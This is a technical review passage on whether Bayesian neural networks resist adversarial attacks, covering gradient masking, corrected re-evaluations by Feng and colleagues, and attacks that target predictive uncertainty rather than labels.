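If there are adversarial examples that the gradients don't lead to, an attack that doesn't use gradients should do better than FGSM or PGD. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti, 2020) tested three such attacks, on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.05. Wicker and Laurenti had also worked on the theorem.

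One was a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of random perturbations and queries the BNN to see how much each raises the loss. It then keeps the better ones, combines them in pairs, changes some at random and repeats. On HMC networks, it found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the MNIST images that gradient attacks had left correctly classified. On Fashion-MNIST, the improvement over PGD was up to 30%.

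Yuan and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to imitate the BNN's predictions, attacked that network with PGD, and applied the resulting perturbations to the BNN's inputs. On the HMC networks for MNIST, this worked considerably better than running PGD on the BNN itself, even though it didn't use the BNN when computing the perturbations. A white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one is a standard sign of gradient masking.

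The remaining alternative, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and querying the model after each. It did about as well as PGD on the HMC networks for MNIST. We would expect this if the true gradient is close to zero, since ZOO estimates the same gradient. It would also happen if the BNN's probabilities were so close to 1 that small changes to the input made no visible difference to them.

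Gradient attacks worked better on cruder approximations of the posterior. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD was about 95% for HMC but only about 10% for SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights from late in ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues read this as support for the theorem, because better approximations had less informative gradients. They also report that the HMC networks stayed considerably more robust than ordinary networks usually are, even against the genetic algorithm. But their PGD ran for only five steps, so the genetic algorithm may have done better partly because PGD was weak. The genetic algorithm is not a strong attack either, since it searches randomly over 784 pixels.

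Bortolussi and colleagues added the missing baseline in 2022. They attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, averaging the gradients over 50 draws. "CW" is an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which also follows gradients. These are the MNIST results for a budget of 0.1, in the version of February 2024:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
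| Variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

By these numbers, HMC has a very large advantage, though its clean accuracy is low for MNIST. They also found ZOO much less effective on BNNs than on ordinary networks, and concluded that BNNs might resist some gradient-free attacks too. But ZOO estimates a gradient, so this is not independent evidence. All the attacks in the table use gradients averaged over the draws. The theorem concerns the same objective, which is weaker than the loss of the averaged prediction.

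### The errors in the code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the 2020 results and found three faults, which all weakened the attack.

The code applied softmax twice, the second time to probabilities. With ten classes, this confines the loss to a range from 1.46, when the right class has probability 1, to 2.46, when a wrong class does, whereas ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. A smaller gradient alone wouldn't affect FGSM, which uses only its signs, but the second softmax also changes how much each class and each draw contribute to the gradient, and this can change the signs.

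The code also attacked the average loss instead of the loss of the averaged prediction, so draws that were already wrong could dominate.

The most serious fault was what Feng and colleagues call numerical overflow. The networks produced very large logits, and the resulting overflow made the gradient exactly zero for a large fraction of samples. In the average, these zeros look the same as opposite gradients cancelling, although the cause is unrelated.

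Brendel and Bethge (2017) had already described this problem in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, which examined a proposal to protect ordinary networks by driving their activations into saturation. Attacks failed on those networks because of numerical limits, and succeeded once Brendel and Bethge stabilised the gradients.

Feng and colleagues' remedy was to divide the logits by 100 while computing the attack. They then measured accuracy on the original network with its original logits, so every error they counted is a real one. With all three faults corrected and 40 steps of PGD, the MNIST results changed completely:

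| Inference | Attack | Reported in 2020 (budget 0.1) | Corrected (budget 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Without an attack, the HMC network scored 95.89%, so the original PGD attack had left its accuracy about where it started.

The corrected PGD result for HMC is 2% accuracy. Noise that destroyed the images would reduce accuracy only to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten digits. The attack must therefore have steered the images towards wrong answers, which requires informative gradients. This network's gradients had not cancelled, even if gradients do cancel in the limit of infinite width.

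### Comparing at the same budget

The two columns of results can't be compared directly, because the corrected attack had three times the budget. The fall from 97% to 2.19% comes partly from the larger budget and partly from the repaired code. Feng and colleagues don't give a corrected figure for the original networks at 0.1, so the exact contribution of each is unknown.

Fashion-MNIST allows a closer comparison. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC under PGD with a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues found 6.73% for their own HMC network at the same budget. Only the newer network is convolutional, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 76 points.

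Another comparison comes from *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), which describes how to train BNNs so that some of their predictions can be proved safe. Feng and colleagues found the same two errors in its code, the second softmax and the averaged gradients. For an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1, they reported accuracy of 40% with these errors and about 6% without them. The errors affect the attack results but not the proofs, which don't depend on any attack.

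Feng and colleagues also tested smaller budgets on their own convolutional networks, varying the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and training length. At small budgets, robust accuracy depended heavily on these choices and on the random seed, so a difference found in one pair of networks could easily be reversed in another. Across the whole range, they found no "marked superiority" of BNNs over ordinary networks.

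This makes the large advantage in Bortolussi and colleagues' table doubtful, though it doesn't directly refute it. The figures Feng and colleagues list as reported are from 2020, and they did not rerun the newer experiment with its ordinary baseline. The February 2024 version predates Feng and colleagues' paper, and Bortolussi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply since.

### BNNs and ordinary networks side by side

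For their main test, Feng and colleagues trained convolutional BNNs with four inference methods and attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, using 40 steps of PGD and ten draws per step. Function-space variational inference, the newest of the four, fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of treating the weights as the main object. The budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST:

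| Model | MNIST clean | MNIST FGSM | MNIST PGD | Fashion clean | Fashion FGSM | Fashion PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 32.79% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 18.45% | 5.37% |
| Variational inference on weights | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 13.95% | 5.50% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 23.93% | 5.45% |
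| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 34.73% | 8.02% |

Under PGD, the ordinary network did slightly better than every BNN on both datasets. The margins are too small to matter, but they provide no evidence that averaging protects against the attack. The result on CIFAR-10 was similar. With a larger network and a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was between 4.23% and 5.25% for the three BNNs and 4.74% for the ordinary network.

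On MNIST, PGD reduces accuracy to below 1% for both function-space inference and inference on weights. The range under FGSM, from 2.60% to 41.94%, therefore reflects how well a single step worked. Taken alone, the FGSM results could misleadingly suggest that function-space inference is far more robust.

Every undefended model collapses at a budget of 0.3, so the test can't detect a modest advantage there. It does rule out the strong claim that averaging makes a BNN immune to gradient attacks, at least for networks like these. The evidence against the weaker claim, that averaging adds some robustness at small budgets, comes from the comparison over a range of budgets, but training choices affected those results enough to obscure a small difference.

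### Two defences that added something to the posterior

*Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2021) starts from the premise that BNNs are already more robust than ordinary networks. Instead of relying on averaging alone, it adds a penalty during training to make them more robust. Feng and colleagues retrained a network with the published MNIST code and found that the code's evaluation attacked one randomly chosen draw instead of the averaged prediction. The code also had the second softmax and an enormous PGD step size, which Feng and colleagues give as 10,000.

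With a step that large, PGD only jumps between corners of the allowed cube and can never stop at a point inside it. Feng and colleagues reduced the step to a tenth of the budget and corrected the other faults:

| Budget | Attack | Original evaluation | Corrected evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| 0.16 | PGD | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| 0.3 | PGD | 3.64% | 0.04% |

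Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit at a budget of 0.16. That budget is the same before and after the correction, so the difference comes from the evaluation alone. But even the original PGD attack left little accuracy, so the errors exaggerated a robustness that was already small. The table has no BNN trained without the penalty, so we can't use it to measure what the penalty adds.

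*Adv-BNN* (2018) combines a BNN with adversarial training, alternating between PGD steps on the inputs and updates to the distribution over the weights. It reported significant improvements over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Zimmermann's retest found that averaging the gradients over several draws removed the advantage at a budget of 0.07. The outcome was similar at a budget of 0.035 with 150 steps, where the BNN's accuracy on STL-10 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, compared with 30.6% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Zimmermann had tuned the ordinary network's training, which made it more robust than the original paper's baseline.

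Zimmermann then trained the BNN against the stronger attack as well. This version kept 31.2% accuracy at the smaller budget and 13.4% at the larger one, compared with 30.6% and 10.8% for the ordinary network. Zimmermann considers this advantage small enough that the choice of settings could explain it. The test covered only STL-10 because the published code for the other datasets had problems. It also used the average-loss objective, so an attack on the averaged prediction might lower the BNN's accuracy further.

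The BNN's remaining robustness is similar to that of an adversarially trained ordinary network, which suggests that adversarial training produced it and the posterior added little.

### The theorem after the retests

Feng and colleagues explicitly accept that the theoretical analysis is correct in its limit, but they object that it doesn't seem to explain anything observed in real networks. The theorem could still be useful if someone could measure how far a given BNN is from the limit, or show that the gradient shrinks fast enough with width to matter at practical sizes. The two-feature experiment is a start, but its HMC networks still had a measurable slope off the line at 512 neurons.

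The retests also don't show how robust a large BNN with an accurate posterior would be. Feng and colleagues ran HMC only on a convolutional network that they describe as having 100,000 parameters, and they call the robustness of larger HMC networks an open question. They trained on 10,000 images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 small steps between samples. They report about 96% accuracy on clean images for this setup in their appendix but 99.26% in the results table, and they don't explain the difference. A defender of the theorem could fairly answer that such a short run may be far from the exact posterior. The same answer applies to the 2020 experiments, which used a short run on a larger network.

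Later work has not closed this gap. Arnstad and colleagues (2026) sampled much more thoroughly, running four independent HMC chains that each discarded 1,000 samples and kept 1,000, but their networks had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. Other recent work no longer relies on averaging for protection. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) fits the posterior to training inputs altered by a simulated attacker.

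## What an attack on the predictive mean leaves untested

The dispute over whether BNNs resist gradient attacks has mostly been about labels. Even a flawless test of the labels covers only part of what people want from a Bayesian model. The argument has four steps:

1. People use Bayesian models for their uncertainty as well as their labels.
2. Decisions to abstain, to flag an unfamiliar input or to take the action with the highest expected utility depend on more than the most probable label or the predictive mean.
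3. The perturbation that most harms the mean is generally not the one that most harms these decisions.
4. Surviving an attack on the mean therefore does not show that these decisions are safe.

### Decisions that need more than a label

Few people would approximate a posterior just to get labels, since an ordinary network predicts them with less compute. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) considers probabilistic predictions typically more relevant than point predictions for managing risk and supporting decisions, though harder to construct and communicate. Feng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attacks. They argue that evaluators should attack more than accuracy, because a key use of BNNs is to detect unfamiliar inputs.

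Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of a company that lends only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. Suppose the company requires a predicted repayment probability of at least 0.8, and the model gives 0.9 to an applicant who will repay and 0.6 to one who will default. If an attacker shifts these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.85, the company rejects the first applicant and lends to the second. The model still predicts repayment for both, so its accuracy hasn't changed, and a monitor that tracks accuracy would not detect the attack. The perturbations can also be smaller than those needed to change a predicted label, because neither applicant has to cross the decision boundary.

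In classification, the averaged probabilities are the whole posterior predictive distribution (PPD) of the label, but a single test of them doesn't cover everything. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), a paper on proving properties of networks with random weights, treats robust classification and robust out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as separate conditions. Robust classification requires the true class to have a higher averaged probability than any other class at every input within the budget. Robust OOD detection requires that no class's averaged probability exceed a chosen level at any input near an unfamiliar image. An evaluator who measures only robust accuracy doesn't test the OOD condition.

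In regression, the best decision depends on the loss function. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) includes this dependence in its definition of a robust decision, which must stay within a safe set for every input in a region. Under squared error, the best decision is the predictive mean. Under a loss that penalizes overestimates 19 times as heavily as underestimates, it is the 5th percentile of the PPD, which depends on the distribution's spread as well as its mean.

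### A regression with exact answers

Take a Bayesian linear regression with two features, similar to one that Arce and colleagues simulated. The posterior for the two coefficients has mean $\mu = (-1, 2)$ and covariance $\Sigma = 0.25\,I$, meaning that the coefficients are uncorrelated and each has variance 0.25. The noise variance is $\sigma^2 = 1$. For an input $x$, the PPD is Gaussian, with

$$\text{mean} = \mu^\top x, \qquad \text{variance} = x^\top \Sigma\, x + \sigma^2 .$$

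At $x = (1, 1)$, the mean is $-1 + 2 = 1$ and the variance is $0.25 \times 2 + 1 = 1.5$.

Now suppose that a buyer is considering a contract that pays $y$ but carries a penalty of 15 if $y$ falls below −1. The buyer accepts if the expected payoff is positive. An attacker may move $x$ by an L2 distance of 1:

| Direction of the step | Mean | Variance | Chance that $y < -1$ | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
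| None | 1 | 1.50 | 5% | 0.23 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 2.42 | 10% | −0.49 |
| (−1, 2) | 3.24 | 1.97 | 0.1% | 3.22 |
| (1, −2) | −1.24 | 1.53 | 58% | −9.87 |

The direction (2, 1) is perpendicular to $\mu$, so a step along it doesn't change the mean. The variance rises to 2.42, close to the maximum of 2.46 for a step of this length. The chance of a penalty doubles, and the buyer now refuses a contract that was worth accepting. A test that scores each step by how far it moves the mean gives this one zero. It gives the highest possible score, 2.24, to the step along (−1, 2), which makes the contract look better and doesn't change the buyer's decision.

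The step along (1, −2) scores 2.24 on the same test and harms the buyer far more than a change in variance does. So an evaluator who attacked the mean in both directions would have found that this buyer is vulnerable, but not that an attacker can manipulate the variance.

That overlap disappears if we give the model a known intercept of 1 and a coefficient mean of (0, 0), and keep everything else the same. The predictive mean is then 1 for every input, so no attack can change it, and the model passes every test of the mean. But a unit step from (1, 1) directly away from the origin still raises the variance from 1.5 to 2.46 and lowers the expected payoff from 0.23 to about −0.5.

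The two attacks move inputs in different directions because they follow different gradients. The gradient of the mean is $\mu$ at every input, while the gradient of the variance is $2\Sigma x$, which in this example points away from the origin. Arce and colleagues saw both patterns in their simulations, where every attack on the mean ran parallel to the coefficient mean and most attacks on the spread moved inputs away from the training data.

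### Weak search and narrow objective

An attack can miss a weakness because it optimises its objective poorly or because its objective doesn't cover that weakness. Better optimisation can fix the problems caused by too few steps, masked gradients or a second softmax, but not an objective that is too narrow. In the regression above, the strongest L2 attack on the mean has an exact solution, which is a step of the full allowed size along $\mu$ or directly against it. More restarts couldn't improve on that solution, and it still gives no information about the effect of the step along (2, 1).

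A mathematical proof of robustness is stronger evidence than a failed attack because it covers every allowed input. *BNN-DP* (2023) offers such proofs for BNNs, but they concern the class with the highest averaged probability or, in regression, the average output. A model could therefore have a proof of robustness that puts no limit on its variance.

The property under test determines whether an attack's objective is too narrow. The average loss over posterior draws is the wrong objective even for testing whether predicted labels are robust, as was AutoAttack's objective for the defences with dummy classes.

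Feng and colleagues' checklist for testing BNNs addresses both problems. Much of it improves the search, but the final item is to design the attack for the whole pipeline, which may mean targeting uncertainty as well as accuracy.

Doubling the number of steps can reveal that an attack's search is too weak, but there is no similar check for whether its objective is too narrow. If robust accuracy levels off as the steps increase, the search for wrong labels may be as good as it can get, but the evaluator still has to ask what else the model's users rely on.

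Attacks on uncertainty have the same limitation. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) points out that robustness to attacks with one goal does not directly carry over to attacks with another. For example, testing whether an attacker can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar doesn't show whether an attacker can raise the model's uncertainty on ordinary inputs.

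Training a model against label attacks can also leave its OOD detection vulnerable. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, studied Dirichlet-based models, in which a single network outputs a distribution over class probabilities. They trained these models against label attacks, then measured how many inputs each could provably keep classifying as familiar or unfamiliar under small changes. At one setting, one model did so for 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images, which were familiar, but for none of the unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. Without this training, the figures were 83.2% and 3.7%. Other models had the opposite imbalance, and no model did well on both kinds of input. These models are not BNNs, and the results depend on the threshold between familiar and unfamiliar, but they give no reason to think that making labels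 robust also makes OOD detection robust.

### Attacks on the mean often damage uncertainty too

There is good evidence that attacks on labels also damage uncertainty estimates, so a defender of the standard test could argue that a separate attack on uncertainty is unnecessary. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacks CLIP, a non-Bayesian network that matches images with text, using PGD, CW and AutoAttack with a budget of only 1/255. On most of 16 datasets, accuracy and predictive entropy fell together, so the model became more confident as it made more mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that PGD aimed only at accuracy could also defeat the uncertainty thresholds of BNNs, although FGSM could not.

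*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* compares the two kinds of attack on one undefended BNN. It uses MNIST and an L2 budget of 2. The negative log-likelihood is $-\log$ of the probability given to the true digit, averaged over the images:

| Attack | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0.12 |
| PGD on the label | 6% | 16.33 |
| PGD on the predictive entropy | 89% | 0.41 |

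The label attack did far more damage by both measures. The negative log-likelihood is essentially the loss that a label attack is designed to raise, so it isn't independent evidence about uncertainty. A value of 16.33 shows that the model often gave the true digit a probability near zero, but not whether it put the rest on one wrong digit or spread it over all nine. The entropy attack lowered accuracy by only seven points, so an evaluator who checked only the predicted labels would have thought it nearly harmless.

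In regression, the two attacks had much more similar effects. On a dataset of wines with quality scores from 3 to 8, PGD on the mean raised the BNN's root mean squared error from 0.75 to 15.19, and the entropy attack raised it to 15.63.

With two classes, the attacks can coincide. Entropy is highest at the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, so lowering the probability of the true class raises the entropy until the label flips. Ledda and colleagues use this to argue that a model trained to resist label flips should also resist attacks that raise its entropy.

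A prediction can keep its label under attack and still become much more uncertain. Suppose an attack on a binary classifier lowers the probability of the true class from 0.95 to 0.60. The label and the robust accuracy don't change, but the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. A system that abstains when entropy exceeds 0.5 would no longer answer. In this case the label attack found the damaging perturbation, and the evaluator only needed to record the entropy along with the label to notice it.

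That shortcut fails with more classes. In a ten-class model, the true class might have a probability of 0.51 and a single rival 0.49, for an entropy of 0.69. If the other nine classes share the 0.49 equally, the entropy is 1.77. The label and the cross-entropy loss are the same in both cases, so a label attack may never find the second case.

Ledda and colleagues note that resisting label flips does not in itself prevent an attacker from lowering the entropy, because the regions where entropy is lowest don't lie on the decision boundary. A label attack also doesn't test the model on unfamiliar inputs at all, because they have no correct label to flip.

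### When the labels already fail

Another objection is that a model whose accuracy collapses under attack has failed, so nothing else needs testing. This is right for anyone who uses only the model's labels. The collapse is also enough to reject a model that must label every input correctly against a white-box attacker.

When a system can abstain, a wrong label does little harm if the system withholds it. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tests a classifier of landmines and unexploded ordnance (UXO) that uses Monte Carlo dropout. The classifier labeled one clean image correctly with an uncertainty of 0.222. FGSM and PGD both caused misclassifications, but they also raised the uncertainty considerably, PGD more than FGSM. That rise matters to someone clearing a minefield because it warns them that the label may be wrong.

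The opposite happened with CLIP, where the errors came with more confidence. The side effects of a label attack evidently vary between models, so an evaluator can't predict them from the robust accuracy. The landmine result also covers only an attacker who ignored the uncertainty. An attacker who knew about the warning would try to suppress it, which neither FGSM nor PGD on the label does deliberately.

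Kopetzki and colleagues would rather a model classify an adversarial example correctly than flag it, because a meaningless change to an image would not fool a person looking at it. By that standard, a model that flags its errors still falls short. But PGD at the usual budgets makes undefended BNNs and ordinary networks alike misclassify, so any advantage of the Bayesian approach would have to come from abstaining when the model would be wrong, which robust accuracy doesn't measure.

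### Noise that the attacker cannot change

The objection with the firmest mathematical basis applies to regression. If the noise variance is constant, an attacker who changes the input can alter only the epistemic part of the predictive variance. That part shrinks as data accumulate, so with enough data the attacker can change the variance very little.

The regression example makes this concrete. Suppose each coefficient has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the features are uncorrelated with unit variance. After $n$ observations, the variance of each coefficient is roughly $1/(1+n)$, so the 0.25 used above corresponds to only three observations. With the coefficient mean held at (−1, 2), the same unit step along (2, 1) has these effects:

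| Observations | Variance before | Variance after | Chance that $y < -1$, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.42 | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.52 | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 700 | 1.003 | 1.008 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

With 700 observations, the attack on the spread has almost no effect, while a unit step along $\mu$ still moves the mean by 2.24, so testing the mean is nearly a complete test for this model. Arce and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their simulation with 1,000 observations, and reduced the number to ten to study attacks on the spread. Even then, a budget of 1 was not enough to reach their target of four times the original variance.

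But the objection holds only if the noise is constant. If the model estimates a different noise variance for each input, an attacker can look for inputs where that estimate is high or low. In classification, aleatoric uncertainty nearly always varies with the input. The entropy in the two-class example could rise from 0.20 to 0.67 even if the model had enough data to determine the weights exactly, because the attack moves the input towards a region where the classes are harder to tell apart.

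The data must also cover every direction in which the attacker can move. Arce and colleagues repeated their simulation with 1,000 observations of two features with a correlation of about 0.98. This time an attack with a budget of 2 raised the variance, though it also shifted the mean. The increase was probably small. If the noise variance was again 1, the variance could rise by at most about 0.05 under the formula for the PPD, because even data with such a high correlation contain some information about each feature separately.

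The effect becomes large when the correlation is perfect. Suppose the two features are equal in every training example and the true coefficients are again −1 and 2. The data then determine the sum of the coefficients, which is 1, but not their difference. With the same prior, the posterior mean approaches (0.5, 0.5), and the predictive mean at (1, 1) is still 1. A unit step along (1, −1) leaves that mean unchanged and raises the variance from 1 to 2, however many training examples there are. The chance that $y$ falls below −1 rises from 2.3% to 7.9%.

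Along a direction in which the training data don't vary, the slopes of the draws cancel in the mean, as in the theorem by Bortolussi and colleagues. But the predictions of the individual draws still diverge, so the variance grows. A user may well want a model to become less certain about inputs unlike its training data. But an attacker can use the same response to make a system abstain on ordinary inputs, by perturbing them in the directions where an attack on the mean has no gradient to follow.

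## Attacks on the uncertainty of Bayesian classifiers

A BNN's posterior draws tend to give different predictions for inputs unlike its training data. If adversarial examples are also unlike the training data, the perturbation that causes an error should raise the model's uncertainty too, and a simple threshold on that uncertainty would detect the attack. Researchers tested this idea in 2017 and 2018 and got encouraging results, but these did not hold against stronger attacks or attacks that targeted the uncertainty.

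### Uncertainty as an alarm

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of BNN on MNIST and ran FGSM on the prediction averaged over 100 posterior draws. They tracked predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of draws that disagree with the most common label. Accuracy fell quickly as the perturbation budget grew, but all three measures rose, much as they did under random Gaussian noise. Perturbations from an ordinary network had the same effect. Rawat and colleagues concluded that BNNs could be used to detect adversarial examples.

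They had tested only single-step attacks on MNIST. Smith and Gal also tried iterative attacks, on photographs of cats and dogs. They expected predictive entropy to be a poor way to detect attacks, because an attack that pushes the probability of a wrong class towards 1 also lowers the entropy. It may lower the mutual information too, since mutual information can never exceed the entropy.

Their model was a standard image network with Monte Carlo dropout before its final layer and 20 passes per prediction. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale:

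| Attack | Labels changed | AUC, entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Basic iterative method | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Momentum iterative method | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Under the iterative attacks, adversarial images nearly always had lower entropy than harmless ones, so an entropy threshold would have flagged the wrong images. Mutual information seemed to detect the attacks moderately well.

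Smith and Gal did not consider dropout a convincing defence. They searched a two-dimensional map of MNIST-like images and found meaningless ones that the dropout network classified confidently. They attributed these failures to the dropout approximation, which captures only one mode of the posterior, and found that combining several dropout networks removed some of them.

The best uncertainty measure for detecting adversarial examples can depend on the attack, which a defender doesn't know when choosing the measure. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found that epistemic measures were worse than total or aleatoric ones at detecting FGSM examples, but the best at detecting PGD examples.

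### Confident errors on Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes went through the same change of fortune within about a year. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, reported that uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios, even without tuning. Then Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the uncertainty into the attack:

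$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x),$$

where the confidence is in the wrong class. They attacked a Gaussian process classifier because a BNN's uncertainty changes too abruptly for the optimiser to follow easily. The tasks were small two-class problems, such as separating 3s from 8s, with 750 training examples.

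The attack produced a wrong label every time, though the confidence was often about 0.948, just below the target. Keeping the uncertainty low required almost no extra perturbation. For 3s and 8s, the average perturbation was 0.030 with the uncertainty constraint and 0.029 without it.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the same images to a BNN, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. In contrast, when the BNN misclassified images perturbed by the CW attack on an ordinary network, its uncertainty was mostly high. A detector that relies on uncertainty could therefore pass a test against standard attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows that the images must produce low uncertainty, even if that attacker never had access to the BNN. Grosse and colleagues concluded that uncertainty measures can't serve as a defence.

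### The cats-and-dogs test repeated

The mutual-information result of Smith and Gal still stood as evidence for BNNs on realistic images until Feng and colleagues examined its code.

One fault was in the code's use of batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations. These layers use the mean and variance of the current batch of images during training and should use stored values afterwards. The code left them in training mode and processed the clean, adversarial and noisy images in separate groups. An image's uncertainty could therefore depend on its group, giving the detector information it would not have when deployed.

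Smith and Gal had added noisy images to the harmless group so that the detector would have to distinguish attacks from ordinary noise, but these images were also flawed. The code clipped their pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, although the values were on a 0-to-255 scale and had been shifted to centre them. Clipping removed most of the information and made the images very similar to one another, and the model's epistemic uncertainty about them was very low. The detector's score therefore included credit for ranking adversarial images above nearly blank ones.

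A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the harmless images were damaged in this way and that all of these scored below every adversarial image. A score that did no better than guessing on the other half would still have an AUC of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75 ,$$

slightly more than Smith and Gal reported for any attack.

The code also applied softmax twice, which weakened the attacks. With all the errors corrected, Feng and colleagues measured the model's accuracy as it rejected more of its most uncertain inputs. Accuracy should rise if the rejected inputs are mostly adversarial, but it stayed flat or fell, even under the original ten-step attack on the label. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. They did not recompute the AUC, so their results are not directly comparable with the original figures.

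The gradients shrank during 40-step PGD, so they also built a stronger attack. It first targeted the network with dropout switched off, then took 40 steps to lower the full model's uncertainty. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector failed completely.

### Pointing PGD at the entropy

An attacker who targets uncertainty can run PGD on the predictive entropy instead of the cross-entropy loss. With $\bar p_c$ for the averaged probability of class $c$, the gradient is

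$$\nabla_x H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \log \bar p_c \;\nabla_x \bar p_c .$$

The chain rule also produces a term $-\sum_c \nabla_x \bar p_c$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The attacker steps along the sign of the entropy gradient to raise the entropy, and in the opposite direction to lower it. The projection onto the budget stays the same. The formula doesn't contain the true label, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

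With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the leading class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $p$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is negative when $p$ is above one half. An attack that lowers the entropy therefore raises the probability of the leading class, whether or not that class is correct. If the model's prediction is correct, the attack only makes the model more confident in it.

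Whether raising or lowering the entropy does harm thus depends on the input. An attacker raises it on a correctly classified image so that the model abstains, and lowers it on a misclassified or unfamiliar image so that the model answers when it should not.

The gradient of the entropy disappears at both extremes of confidence. When the predicted probabilities are evenly split, the entropy is at its maximum, and an attack needs a random start to move away from it. When the model is almost certain, the probabilities barely respond to the input, and an attack that tries to raise the entropy can run into the same rounding problems as an attack on the label of an overconfident model.

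Lowering and raising the predictive entropy also differ in their effect on epistemic uncertainty. Pushing the entropy close to zero forces the mutual information close to zero, so both measures show low uncertainty. Raising the entropy need not raise the mutual information, because every draw's prediction may move towards an even split between the classes. An attacker who wants the draws to disagree has to use the mutual information, or the variance between draws, as the objective.

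### Reordering confidence without changing a label

A system that answers only when it is confident depends on the order in which the model ranks its predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv designed their Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) to ruin that order and leave every label as it was. For each image, ACE works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted label, and take the sign.
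2. If the label is correct, take one step of size $\epsilon$ that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take one that raises it.
3. If the step changes the label, halve $\epsilon$ and try again from the original image, up to 15 times. If no step works, leave the image alone.

The attacker needs the true label for the second instruction, because lowering the confidence of a wrong answer would help the defender. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that true labels may be hard to get in a large attack, and suggest using another accurate model's predictions instead. Some attackers wouldn't need true labels, such as one who wants a lender to be confident about every approval.

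To measure the damage, they ranked the images by confidence and computed the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better.

One of their targets was EfficientNetB0, an ordinary network with 77.67% accuracy on ImageNet. Its AURC was 0.069. If the ranking were random, the error rate would be the same at every level of confidence, and the AURC would equal the overall error rate, $e = 0.223$. In the worst possible ranking, every wrong answer comes before every right one, which gives

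$$e + e\log\tfrac{1}{e} \approx 0.558 .$$

With a perturbation budget of 0.005, about 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, ACE raised the AURC to 0.553. Nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions were then wrong, though overall accuracy was still 77.67%.

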